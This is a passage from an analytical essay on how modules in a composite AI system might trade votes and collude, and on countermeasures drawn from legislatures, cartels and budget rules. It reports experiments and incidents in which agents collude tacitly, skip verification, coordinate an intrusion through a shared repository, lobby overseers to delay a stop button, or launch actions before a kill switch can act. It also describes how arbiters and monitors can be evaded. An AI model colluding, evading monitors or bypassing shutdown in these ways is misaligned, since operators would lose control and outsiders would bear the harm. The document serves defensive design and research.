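Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, describe the same difficulty among legislators. One group wants dams and bridges, another wants a regulatory agency, and they exchange votes. Once the dams are built, the first group has little reason to keep supporting the agency. They criticise earlier models of vote trading in which all bills and payoffs are known in advance and later sessions cannot undo a bargain. They argue that Congress developed institutions, above all its committee system, to enforce such bargains. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, argue that party organisation outside the chamber plays a similar role by stabilising coalitions that would be unstable under majority rule alone.

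Modules have no committees or parties unless someone builds an equivalent, but a trade can survive without them. A single vote may cover both plans, so that neither side can defect. Something may punish the side that does. Or the modules may expect to deal with each other again. Suppose sales and supply face a similar pair of plans every quarter, and each stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. Breaking the deal gains a module 4 now and costs it 6 in every later quarter. If d is the probability that another quarter follows, keeping the deal pays when

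6d / (1 − d) ≥ 4

which means when d is at least 0.4. Two modules that will probably meet again can therefore sustain the trade quite easily.

A module harmed by a trade can sometimes break it too. *Generous legislators?* models vote trading as a repeated game and finds that the legislators who bear the costs may split a coalition by offering their own support. Reliability could offer to vote for the sales plan if sales opposes the supply plan. Sales would then get 10 instead of 6, and reliability would lose 8 instead of 16. Outsiders would still lose 5, so the counteroffer would only reduce the damage.

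### Separate votes on separate actions

The simplest measure is to forbid bundles such as the quarterly programme, which sales and supply could both support without relying on each other's promises. If they have to vote on each item separately, they face the dilemma again, because each must rely on the other's promise.

Most US state constitutions contain a single-subject rule, which requires each bill to deal with one subject and is usually justified as a way to prevent logrolling. The rule stops legislators from bundling a trade into one bill, but two who trust each other can still trade votes across two bills. *Logrolling in Congress*, by Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, gives a reason to expect that they will. It compares roll-call votes with the personal ties that members of Congress formed in their school years, and finds that connected members tended to vote together,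 to a degree that depended on how much the bill mattered to a member's own agenda. Separating votes therefore does least to prevent trades when the voters have another reason to keep their promises.

In an AI system, the rule would need two additions. The first is a ban on conditional approvals, because a module that can submit "yes to the purchase if the campaign passes" can recreate the bundle more reliably than any legislator could. The second is a definition of a separate action, because "subject" can be read broadly or narrowly. A workable test is whether the system could carry out one action without the other. The sales campaign and the component purchase are clearly separate by this test, but a database change and the code that depends on it are not, and splitting them could leave a repair half finished.

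An operator could go further and let any module call a second vote before an approved plan takes effect. If both plans had passed, sales could reopen the supply plan and vote against it, and supply could then do the same to the sales plan. Giving each module permanent control of its own area, with no way to reopen its decisions, would instead protect a trade, much as Weingast and Marshall's committees do. This is a common way to organise agents because it reduces conflict.

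These measures can also block useful trades. When each plan harms reliability and outsiders by only 1, the trade adds 8 to the total, and voting on the plans separately loses that gain. Second votes would also unsettle useful agreements, and a system that reopens every decision may finish very little.

### Narrower messages

A trade that rests on promises requires a way to make them. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the measures people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose AI counterparts for each. Under market design, they suggest sealed, one-shot submissions and message formats restricted to what the task needs. Their human example is a European Commission case in which container shipping companies had to stop announcing price rises they might not carry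 out. If modules can only fill in fields for cost, deadline and risk, they have little room to offer each other support.

Closing one communication channel often leaves another open. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers had used a private channel to fix minimum prices. When they had neither that channel nor any other direct one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings board. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recalls a more serious case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to isolate during a cybersecurity evaluation used a package repository as a message board and coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Votes can also carry signals. A module that can see its partner voted yes can return the favour without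 any message between them, which is one argument for secret voting.

Narrow formats can also cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Luo and colleagues and Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) both use a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, over a series of episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. But a message holds 200 characters and a log runs to thousands, so the rule only ever permits rejection. The agents earn points for accurate verdicts, and the partner's work is usually correct, so rejecting it usually loses them points. At first they follow the rule, but later they begin to accept each other's work without the log. This happened in 93.6% of the interactions that Shi and colleagues ran across ten models.

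Cahyono then lifted the limit for pairs that had already formed this habit, and planted faulty work for one agent to check. The agents read the logs. They accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with each of two models and in 2 of 45 with a third. A format that stops modules from exchanging promises should therefore leave plenty of room for evidence.

### Rotating and replacing modules

Rotation makes repeated dealing less likely. In the two-plan example, it would have to push the chance of another encounter below 40% to work. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' partners, model versions and overseers, and compare this with moving regulators between posts before they grow too close to the firms they oversee.

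The orchestrator may be the most important component to rotate. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, model a legislature in which the same person sets the agenda for two periods. By promising benefits in the second period, the agenda setter can win large majorities in the first for proposals that help few or none of the legislators who vote for them. A setter who will be replaced before the second period cannot make those promises.

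Cahyono tested replacement directly, with pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each pair played until both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs per model at that point, then resumed each one several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents then accepted each other's unverified work.

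| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced and the rewards stopped, the rate of joint acceptance was zero, but only because the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The agent that stayed still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While rewards continued, the remaining agent also helped joint acceptance return sooner. It became established again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek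 pairs returned to it every time, even when both agents were new.

The agent that stayed kept approving the work of a partner that always rejected its own. It got no favour in return, so by the two-part test this collusion was not logrolling. The agent had learned from its own history that a summary was good enough. Rotation should work better against a real trade because it removes the prospect of repayment, so a module would give up 4 for a favour it could no longer collect. But a module that has learned to return favours as a general habit might carry that habit to each new partner.

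Wiping memory is more thorough than changing partners, but it has to be complete. Cahyono deleted either the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons given for verdicts, and joint acceptance continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. A complete wipe also discards what the modules have learned about the job. Cahyono studied only one game, and only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that are slower to collude might stop more easily.

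### Mixing models and adding modules

If copies of one model can easily anticipate each other, trades might be harder to arrange between modules from different developers. The evidence for this is weak. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer running on a different model and left the rewards in place, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms and scored their collusion from 0 to 4. Without any rules, pairs from different developers averaged between 2.93 and 3.60, and pairs of the same model averaged between 2.80 and 3.20.

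Other differences between agents matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had sellers set prices repeatedly for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs per condition. The sellers ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1. The figures show how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
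| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| One seller with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The difference in size had no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The difference in patience helped, for the reason the two-plan arithmetic suggests. A module that optimizes only for the current quarter behaves as if d were 0 and breaks any deal that leaves it with the last vote, so a partner that can predict this has no reason to start the trade. Few operators would otherwise want a short-sighted module, though, since it would also propose short-sighted plans.

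As a system gains modules, more of them must trade to form a majority. If k modules have to trade, each gains 10 from its own plan and loses 4 on each of the others, for a total of 10 − 4(k − 1). With three modules in the system, two must trade, and each gains 6. With five, three must trade, and each gains 2. With seven, four must trade, and each loses 2, so the trade is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that each plan takes 4 from every other module. If a larger system spreads the same total loss across more modules, each trader loses less and the trade becomes worthwhile again, which is Snyder's problem of diffuse interests. The jump to 36% with three sellers is another reason not to rely only on adding modules.

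Using different models is still useful as protection against shared mistakes. It slows cooperation, but the experiments give little reason to expect that it will stop modules from trading when their payoffs favour it.

### Changing what modules earn

The measures so far leave each module with its reason to trade. An operator can remove that reason by rewarding modules for the result of the whole system. Let a module's score combine its own payoff with the total for all three modules, and let a be the weight on the total. In the original example the trade is then worth

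6(1 − a) − 4a = 6 − 10a

to each trader. It stops paying once a exceeds 0.6, so a small bonus for teamwork would not be enough.

In the milder version of the example, where the three modules together gain 2 from the trade, the expression becomes 6 − 4a, which is positive for every weight a up to 1. With fully shared rewards, even the reliability module would vote for both plans, and no module would need to trade. Sharing rewards prevents trades that hurt the system, but it lets through plans that hurt only outsiders. It also takes away the reliability module's reason to object, and no other module had one. Shen and colleagues' consultancy agents, which all served one goal, are a warning of where that can lead. Including the outsiders' losses in the score would solve the problem in the example, if someone can measure them.

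Shared rewards also make it hard for a module to learn which of its own actions helped, because every module receives the same score for their combined work.

Rewarding good outcomes can also teach modules to approve plans without checking them. In Luo and colleagues' version of the checking game, a partner's work is correct about 87% of the time. An agent without the log can therefore expect 8.7 points from its verdict if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects. Penalising wrong acceptances helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose accepting earns 1 when the work is correct and −(1 + λ) when it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 and 1. If p is the chance that the work is correct, unverified acceptance pays unless

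λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At 87% the extra penalty has to exceed about 11, and it grows without limit as the agents become more reliable.

Luo and colleagues instead trained agents with rewards that depended on the evidence behind their verdicts. An agent earned 1 for a correct verdict after reading the log and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earned 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even when the work turned out to be correct. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on fewer than 200 interactions. On ten new sequences of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents kept their full memories and did their own tasks about as well as before. Where the complete log could get through, the share of verdicts that accepted work based on it rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents did not become obstructive.

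This is an impressive result, and the measure reduces cooperation less than any other here. It worked because a simple program could check whether the log had arrived. A module's vote on a sales campaign has no equivalent evidence to check, so the operator would first have to specify what would justify a yes vote.

### Penalties and written bans

A penalty deters a trade when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain. Each trader in the two-plan example gains 6, so if a monitor catches half of all trades, the penalty must be at least 12.

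Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price. Two firms made two goods for an unannounced number of rounds and could not talk to each other. They could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The researchers measured collusion against the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output.

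The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the agents' prompts. In the third, a program checked the public record for signs of market division and applied a published ladder of sanctions. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and ended in suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

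| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the written ban had no reliable effect. For two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The program punished concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to build their score. The lower scores under enforcement therefore show that the firms moved away from the pattern that drew fines, but the firms might still have coordinated in ways that neither the program nor the score would detect. The threat of punishment was not enough on its own, as the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

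Written bans sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient sellers running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices went from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The ban may have worked here because the instruction is clearer for a seller, which can obey by cutting its price, than for a firm that makes one good more cheaply and so has an innocent reason to specialise. But prices fell too far, to roughly the cost of production, and Keppo and colleagues ran only five trials per condition. Adding a ban to a prompt takes little effort, so an operator may as well include one, but they would have to test it on the actual system to know whether it works.

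Agents also need to know what a penalty is for. Cahyono took 10 points from agents for each unverified acceptance, which cancelled what a correct acceptance earned. Without an explanation, both agents still accepted in most episodes. A message naming the violation reduced the rate from 66% to 19% for GPT-6-Luna agents, but only from 100% to 82% and from 98% to 86% for the other two groups.

Idowu and colleagues list milder and harsher alternatives to fines, such as disabling a communication channel, withdrawing a tool or excluding an agent for a time. They note that a developer can relaunch a penalised agent under a new identity. An operator who controls every module avoids that problem but can accidentally recreate it by wiping a module's memory, which also erases any memory of being fined. Frequent rotation and escalating penalties therefore work against each other.

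The main drawback of penalties is that they can discourage honest bargains. Supply gains only 1 by agreeing to the compromise where sales lowers its delivery promise. If the penalty is 12 and the monitor wrongly flags more than one such agreement in twelve, supply does better to refuse. A penalty large enough to deter trades can therefore suppress compromise even when the monitor is right over 90% of the time.

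### Rewarding the first module to report

A leniency programme spares the first cartel member to confess and punishes the rest, so each member doubts that the others will stay silent. Idowu and colleagues cite a cartel of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a version for robots and software agents. Every agent puts down a deposit, and an agent that reports a conspiracy receives the deposits of its other members. In the two-plan example, if the deposit exceeded 6, an agent would gain more by reporting the deal before the vote than by keeping it.

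Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on ten simulated agents that earned 100 for each task. Without a deposit, all the agents colluded. When the researchers removed randomness from the models' answers, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion among Gemini agents, but DeepSeek agents needed 2,000. When answers were most random, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000, or 30 to 40 times the pay for a task, to bring collusion near zero for every model. At a deposit of 1,000, revealing who had reported raised the collusion rate among DeepSeek agents from 63% to 85%. They also report that the scheme restored the group's normal rate of work, but in those runs they assumed that one member would report.

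The trial with physical robots produced something close to a vote trade. One robot arm offered to share its profit with a robot car, which then blocked a second arm from reaching its blocks. The car also started an auction between the two arms. Under the deposit scheme, the models refused such offers, and some looked for chances to report them.

A reward for reporting encourages false reports. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an accuser must risk a deposit, and the manager accepts a report only if the accused agents then act as the accuser predicted. Reports that arrive after the damage has begun earn nothing. If they did earn a reward, sales could collect 10 from its own plan and then report the deal. Idowu and colleagues worry that agents might collude and take turns reporting each other. If the whole reward comes out of the partner's deposit, two modules that do this only pass the same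 money back and forth, but they would profit from a bounty paid by the operator.

Leniency does little to prevent trades that the modules never agreed to. Two modules that have learned to return each other's votes have no promise to disclose, and their reasoning may contain no sign of a conspiracy. The scheme also gives modules a reason to watch each other instead of doing their work, and to avoid favours that others might misreport. A single operator may find it simpler to search its own records for trades.

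### From market cartels to trades inside one system

Much of this evidence comes from markets, where a broken cartel tends to re-form because each seller benefits when the others charge high prices. In a logroll, by contrast, a module takes a loss each time it supports its partner's plan, so separate votes and rotation should work better against logrolls than against cartels. This is an inference from the payoffs, and it would be weaker if modules tended to return favours.

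Trades between modules may also take time to develop. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient sellers needed about 195 rounds on average to settle on high prices, and the checking agents needed several episodes to abandon their rule. A composite system that does one job with a handful of votes may finish before any such pattern forms, although Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds once they could talk in private. The risk is greater in systems that run for months with the same modules and a lasting memory.

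The results on penalties probably carry over best, because they depend on a benchmark for behaviour without collusion, which an operator can construct. In the market, the benchmark was the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. In a composite system, it could be the vote that a copy of the module casts when no favour is on offer. But a competition authority usually wants firms to stop cooperating altogether, whereas a composite system depends on cooperation between its modules, so measures that are harmless in a market may disrupt useful cooperation in a composite system.

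None of these experiments gave modules separate plans that each would otherwise have voted against. The two-plan example could be used to test this with little change. An operator could give three language models the example's payoffs, compare a single vote on both plans with separate votes on each, and vary whether the same models will meet again. If models that would not meet again still traded votes when voting on each plan separately, the payoffs would not explain the trades, and measures that rely on those payoffs would be the wrong place to start.

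## A central arbiter with a veto over actions that harm outsiders

An arbiter is a component or person with no plan of its own that can refuse an action the modules have agreed on. Separate votes, rotation and penalties act on the bargain between modules, while an arbiter leaves the bargaining alone and blocks its harmful results. In the original two-plan example, each plan lowers the total across everyone by 7, so an arbiter that refuses plans with a negative total stops both. It allows the version in which each plan adds 4. It does not need to know whether sales and supply made a deal, so it can also stop harmful plans from modules that have learned to return favours without promising anything.

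The case for an arbiter assumes that it has an interest in the whole, that it can see harm to outsiders, that the modules cannot win its approval by trading favors, and that they obey its vetoes. Snyder's unitary systems relied on similar conditions, with a strong leadership in place of the arbiter.

### An interest in the whole

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why large groups may behave better than small ones. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income bears about 1% of any loss it causes, so it gains from a policy unless the nation loses more than a hundred times what the lobby receives. A group that earns a third of national income stops gaining once the nation loses three times what the group receives. Olson called the larger group's stake an encompassing interest.

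An arbiter for a company's modules can have an encompassing interest in the company but no interest in outsiders. In the milder version of the example, where reliability loses 5 from each plan, the three modules gain a total of 1 from each plan and outsiders lose 5. If the arbiter gives outsiders' losses a weight of w, it refuses the plan when 1 − 5w is negative, so when w is above 0.2. In the beneficial version, the modules gain 5 from each plan and outsiders lose 1, so the arbiter approves at any weight below 5. The weight doesn't have to be precise, because any value between 0.2 and 5 gives the right decision in both versions, but at a weight of zero the arbiter would approve the harmful plans too.

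National cabinets have a similar problem, and many use a similar remedy. A minister who runs a spending department sees the full benefit of her programmes to her supporters, who pay only a small part of the taxes. The finance minister and prime minister usually have no such department. To show what difference they can make, von Hagen and Harden (1995), in *Budget Processes and Commitment to Fiscal Discipline*, model a cabinet of n spending ministers. If each submits a bid and the cabinet votes on the sum, total spending is

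n(αx + γ) / (α + m)

Here x is the spending each minister needs to meet her policy target, α is the importance of meeting it, γ is her private gain from each extra unit of money, and m is the weight the government gives to the burden of taxation. If ministers without departments shape the budget instead, spending is

n(αx + (1 − β)γ) / (α + nm)

where β runs from 0 to 1 and measures their power over the others. Take four ministers, with x = 10, α = 1, γ = 2 and m = 0.1. The cabinet spends 43.6 if it adds up the bids, 34.3 under a weak finance minister (β = 0) and 28.6 under a fully powerful one (β = 1), which is the best amount for the government as a whole. With these numbers, most of the saving comes from having someone consider the whole tax burden. But the model assumes that finance ministers do consider it and does not explain why they would.

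The evidence from government budgets is encouraging. Von Hagen scored the budget rules of twelve European countries, giving high marks for a strong finance minister or prime minister, or for binding targets set early. Between 1986 and 1990, deficits averaged 1.2% of GDP in the three highest-scoring countries and 11.2% in the three lowest-scoring, while public debts averaged 43% and 100%. The score accounts for about a third of the variation in deficits. It also covers limits on parliamentary amendments, the clarity of the budget and control over spending during the year, so the difference can't be attributed to the veto alone.

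In a later study, *The design of fiscal rules and forms of governance*, Hallerberg, Strauch and von Hagen (2006) followed fifteen EU states from 1985 to 2004 and scored how much power each gave its finance minister. Where one party or a coalition of closely aligned parties governed, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top was associated with public debt growing 2.85% of GDP a year more slowly. Where the governing parties were far apart, a strong finance minister had no clear effect, but debt grew more slowly under strict numerical targets that the parties had agreed in advance. Hallerberg and colleagues explain that the finance minister belongs to one of the governing parties, so the others worry about being treated unfairly. A prime minister in a divided coalition also usually lacks the power to dismiss another party's ministers.

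By analogy, an arbiter should suit modules that serve a single operator. Agents that represent different companies are more like a divided coalition, because each company would distrust an arbiter that another company supplied. Limits negotiated in advance may work better for these agents.

### Why a veto may change little

Finance ministers have different kinds of power. In Von Hagen and Harden's examples, Germany's finance minister could veto spending proposals, ministers without departments controlled the agenda and the flow of information in Britain and the Netherlands, and in France they set binding limits for each department. An arbiter with only a veto has to choose between the proposed plan and no plan. If it vetoes the sales plan, everyone gets 0. If it could amend the plan, it might lower the delivery promise to a level that supply could meet, which was the compromise worth 5 in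 total.

However, an arbiter that rewrites plans is also making its own, and could combine them as the agenda setter did in Câmara and Eguia's example. Restricting the arbiter to a veto also limits the damage a bad one can do. If it approves everything, the system does what the modules would have done without it, and if it refuses everything, the system stops. A reasonable compromise is for the arbiter to explain its refusal and the module that proposed the plan to revise it.

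Most US governors have an item veto, which offers a test of something close to a pure veto. It lets them strike single items from a budget bill, and so remove one half of a logroll while keeping the other. Holtz-Eakin (1988), in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, found that this power did not alter state budgets in the long run, but that governors with a political reason to use it changed spending and revenue considerably in the short run. McCormack and Reingewertz, in *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto*, accounted for party control and the legislature's ability to override the governor, and found that the veto had very weak influence, if any.

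These comparisons are imperfect because states choose whether to have an item veto. Von Hagen's review *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions* (2005) cites evidence that fiscal conservatives strengthened the governor's powers when they expected to lose the legislature. States with the veto may therefore have been likely to spend more anyway, which would hide some of its effect. Still, the contrast with finance ministers is plausible. A finance minister can intervene from the first draft of the budget to the last payment, whereas a governor receives a finished bill from legislators who have had time to prepare for a veto.

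A veto also gives modules little reason to stop trading. Suppose the arbiter refuses each plan with probability q, independently of the other. Each trader then expects to gain

(1 − q) · 10 − (1 − q) · 4 = 6(1 − q)

which is positive unless the arbiter refuses every time. A refused plan costs its sponsor nothing, so the sponsor may as well submit it again. An arbiter that catches 90% of harmful plans will let at least one through in seven independent attempts with a probability of 52%. The operator therefore needs a rule that a refused plan can return only with a real change or new evidence.

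### Seeing the costs

The module that proposes a plan usually knows most about it, so an arbiter would have to depend on that module for information. For example, it would need the sales module to forecast late deliveries, and the sales module gains from a low forecast. Von Hagen and Harden describe the same problem in cabinets, where spending ministers understand their own departments best and can gain money by misrepresenting them. They assume that a finance minister can expose waste and inconsistent figures but learns much less about how much a programme is needed. A prime minister could end the bargaining by dictating every budget, but would risk deciding in ignorance.

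#### Splitting a plan

An arbiter that considers actions one at a time can allow too much total harm, even if its estimates are accurate. Suppose it refuses any action that does more than 8 units of harm to outsiders. The sales plan and the supply plan each do 5, so both pass, although together they do 10. The arbiter would have refused a single programme containing both. Separate votes therefore make this kind of limit easier to evade, even though they also make a trade harder to sustain.

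The arbiter therefore has to judge harm cumulatively. It can keep a running total across all modules and refuse any action that would take the total above 8, so that only one of the two plans can pass. If everyone knows that the sales plan comes first, supply has no reason to vote for it, because its own plan would then exceed the limit, and neither plan passes. But if the order is random, each trader has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 4, an average gain of 3, so both still have a reason to trade. The operator should fix the order in advance and tell the modules.

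Resetting the total too often, such as every quarter, reopens the loophole because sales and supply can take turns, with outsiders losing 5 each time. The module that helps in one quarter gives up 4 and expects 10 in the next, so the arrangement is worthwhile if the chance of another quarter is at least 40%. A total covering the past twelve months would stop the second plan. But it would eventually block useful work too, since eight plans that each set outsiders back by 1 would use up the year's allowance. Charging modules for outsiders' losses, instead of capping those losses, would avoid that problem.

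Adding up the harm from each action separately still misses harm that arises only in combination. Customers who leave a rival for faster deliveries can normally go back if the deliveries are late, but not if the supply plan has left the rival without components. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a more serious case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out, and the safeguards did not stop them. A running total would have missed this too, because each task seemed harmless, so the arbiter has to see the plan that the tasks belong to.

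Von Hagen lists four ways in which spending escapes a central budget process, and each has a fairly close equivalent for modules:

| In a government budget | In a composite AI system |
|---|---|
| Funds held outside the budget | A tool or account the arbiter does not monitor |
| Spending that adjusts automatically | A standing permission to reorder stock |
| Other laws that make spending compulsory | A signed contract that obliges the system to act |
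| Guarantees that may fall due later | A delivery promise that may become impossible to keep |

The sales plan is a guarantee of this last kind. It harms outsiders only after the arbiter has approved it, when orders exceed what the system can deliver. Von Hagen also reports that US states with strict limits on deficits tended to switch to kinds of borrowing that the limits did not cover, leaving total debt unaffected. Modules under a cap on measured harm could similarly shift towards harm that nobody measures.

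#### Measuring side effects

Some costs have no price, so an arbiter needs another way to count them. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, measures how much an action changes what an agent could go on to achieve. In a simplified form, the penalty for taking action a in situation s is

(1/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

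Here N is the number of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than the agent's task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, so it avoids breaking things that many goals require, even if nobody has listed those things. In the original experiments, the method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals.

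An arbiter would have to apply the idea to outsiders' abilities instead of the agent's own. Suppose the supply plan reduces a rival's ability to obtain the component from 9 to 2, and its ability to fill existing orders from 8 to 5. The reductions of 7 and 3 average 5, which is the external cost in the example. The original measure also penalises increases, because an agent that becomes much more powerful may be dangerous, but an arbiter concerned with harm to outsiders would count only the reductions.

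The best-known demonstrations took place in small simulated worlds. Turner and colleagues moved from simple grids to SafeLife, a game with larger and more changeable environments, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. An agent can learn the Q values there through repeated trials, but a company cannot replay a market thousands of times. Its arbiter could still use the formula as a list of questions to ask about a plan, but would have to answer them with a language model's guesses about what each rival or customer could still do.

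The measure also has a loophole. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to act freely while the first agent's own abilities stayed about the same. A composite system already contains other agents, so the arbiter has to measure the effects of the whole system.

### Whether the modules can buy approval

A veto gives the other modules a reason to win over the arbiter. The original trade brings sales and supply 12 between them, so they could give up anything less than 12 for the arbiter's approval and still come out ahead. If the operator rates the arbiter on how quickly the system finishes its work, every refusal lowers its rating. The modules can then reward approval without money, by keeping the rest of the queue simple, which makes the arbiter a third party to the logroll.

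An agent can also influence an overseer while obeying every order. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that runs a factory for 25 steps and responds correctly to a stop button. The people in charge of the button pressed it after six steps if the agent could not lobby them. An agent that could lobby them did so to postpone the press, and at the higher levels of lobbying power they never pressed the button.

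More realistic evidence comes from simulated governments. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had 21 to 28 language-model agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. They compared a concentrated executive, an elected legislature with economic planning, and a federal system with separated branches, including an audit office and courts. A different model checked the transcripts for bribery, fraud, favouritism and other abuses. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear failure.

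| Model | Concentrated executive | Legislature with planning | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, as long as the model does not fail almost everywhere. The separated branches did surprisingly poorly given that they had auditors and judges, so giving an agent the title of auditor evidently does not ensure that it checks anyone. But each figure rests on only 8 to 12 runs. With ten runs per structure, a gap as large as Claude's, 40% versus 80%, would arise by chance about one time in six if the two structures were equally prone to failure. The structures also differed in their institutions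 and economic rules, and none isolated the effect of a veto. The simple safeguards in the study reduced the risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures.

An operator can make the arbiter harder to draw into trades. The operator should rate it on the accuracy of its decisions, and can test this by including some plans whose effects are already known. Rewarding refusals would be as bad as rewarding approvals. The modules should submit evidence in a fixed form and have no private channel to the arbiter. If the operator also picks the arbiter at random from a pool for each case, the modules cannot predict which arbiter will decide it. Restricting communication and choosing arbiters at random work for the same reasons that narrow messages and rotation work against trades between modules.

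### Whether the modules obey

The operator can sometimes enforce the veto without relying on the modules to obey it. If the purchasing account requires the arbiter's digital signature, for example, the supply module cannot buy the components without approval. Where the modules can act without approval, the operator has to rely on them to wait for it.

That willingness can disappear when agents act as a group. In the model of Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, an agent can act at once and override the human's kill switch, wait for the human to decide, or switch itself off. Both agent and human want the best outcome, but the agent is unsure what that is and the human sometimes chooses badly. Suppose a single agent expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and doing nothing is worth 0. It prefers to wait when

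|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. If β doubles, that range halves. A careless arbiter therefore gives modules a reason to bypass it even when they share its aims.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents under the same marketing manager, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, the result is a weighted average of the two. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off. But when both are active, an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, so each launches its own first. The agents expect −0.10 and 0.10 when both launch, but would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

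Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum can bring the problem back. If acting together adds a fixed 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. The proof also assumes that all agents receive the same payoff, so it does not show that sales and supply would wait in the two-plan example, even though the payoffs there do add up. As possible remedies, they suggest designing the agents' actions so that their values roughly add up, making each agent's reward reflect its effect on the others, and rewarding agents for waiting.

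A refusal also has to bind any subagents a module creates. Nayebi (2026) sets out formal conditions for accepting shutdown, one of which is that an agent's subagents and successors must also respect shutdown commands. Without a similar rule, supply could respond to a refusal by handing the purchase to a new subagent.

The more a module's capabilities exceed the arbiter's, the harder it is to guarantee that the module will obey. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers why such an agent would accept a constraint it could overcome. It might value being constrained, but training an agent to do so is the alignment problem. The system's architecture might make the constraint impossible to evade, but nobody has demonstrated this for agents far more capable than people. The agent might also conclude that keeping human trust is worthwhile, but then it would obey only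 as long as it held that view.

#### Refused plans can spread

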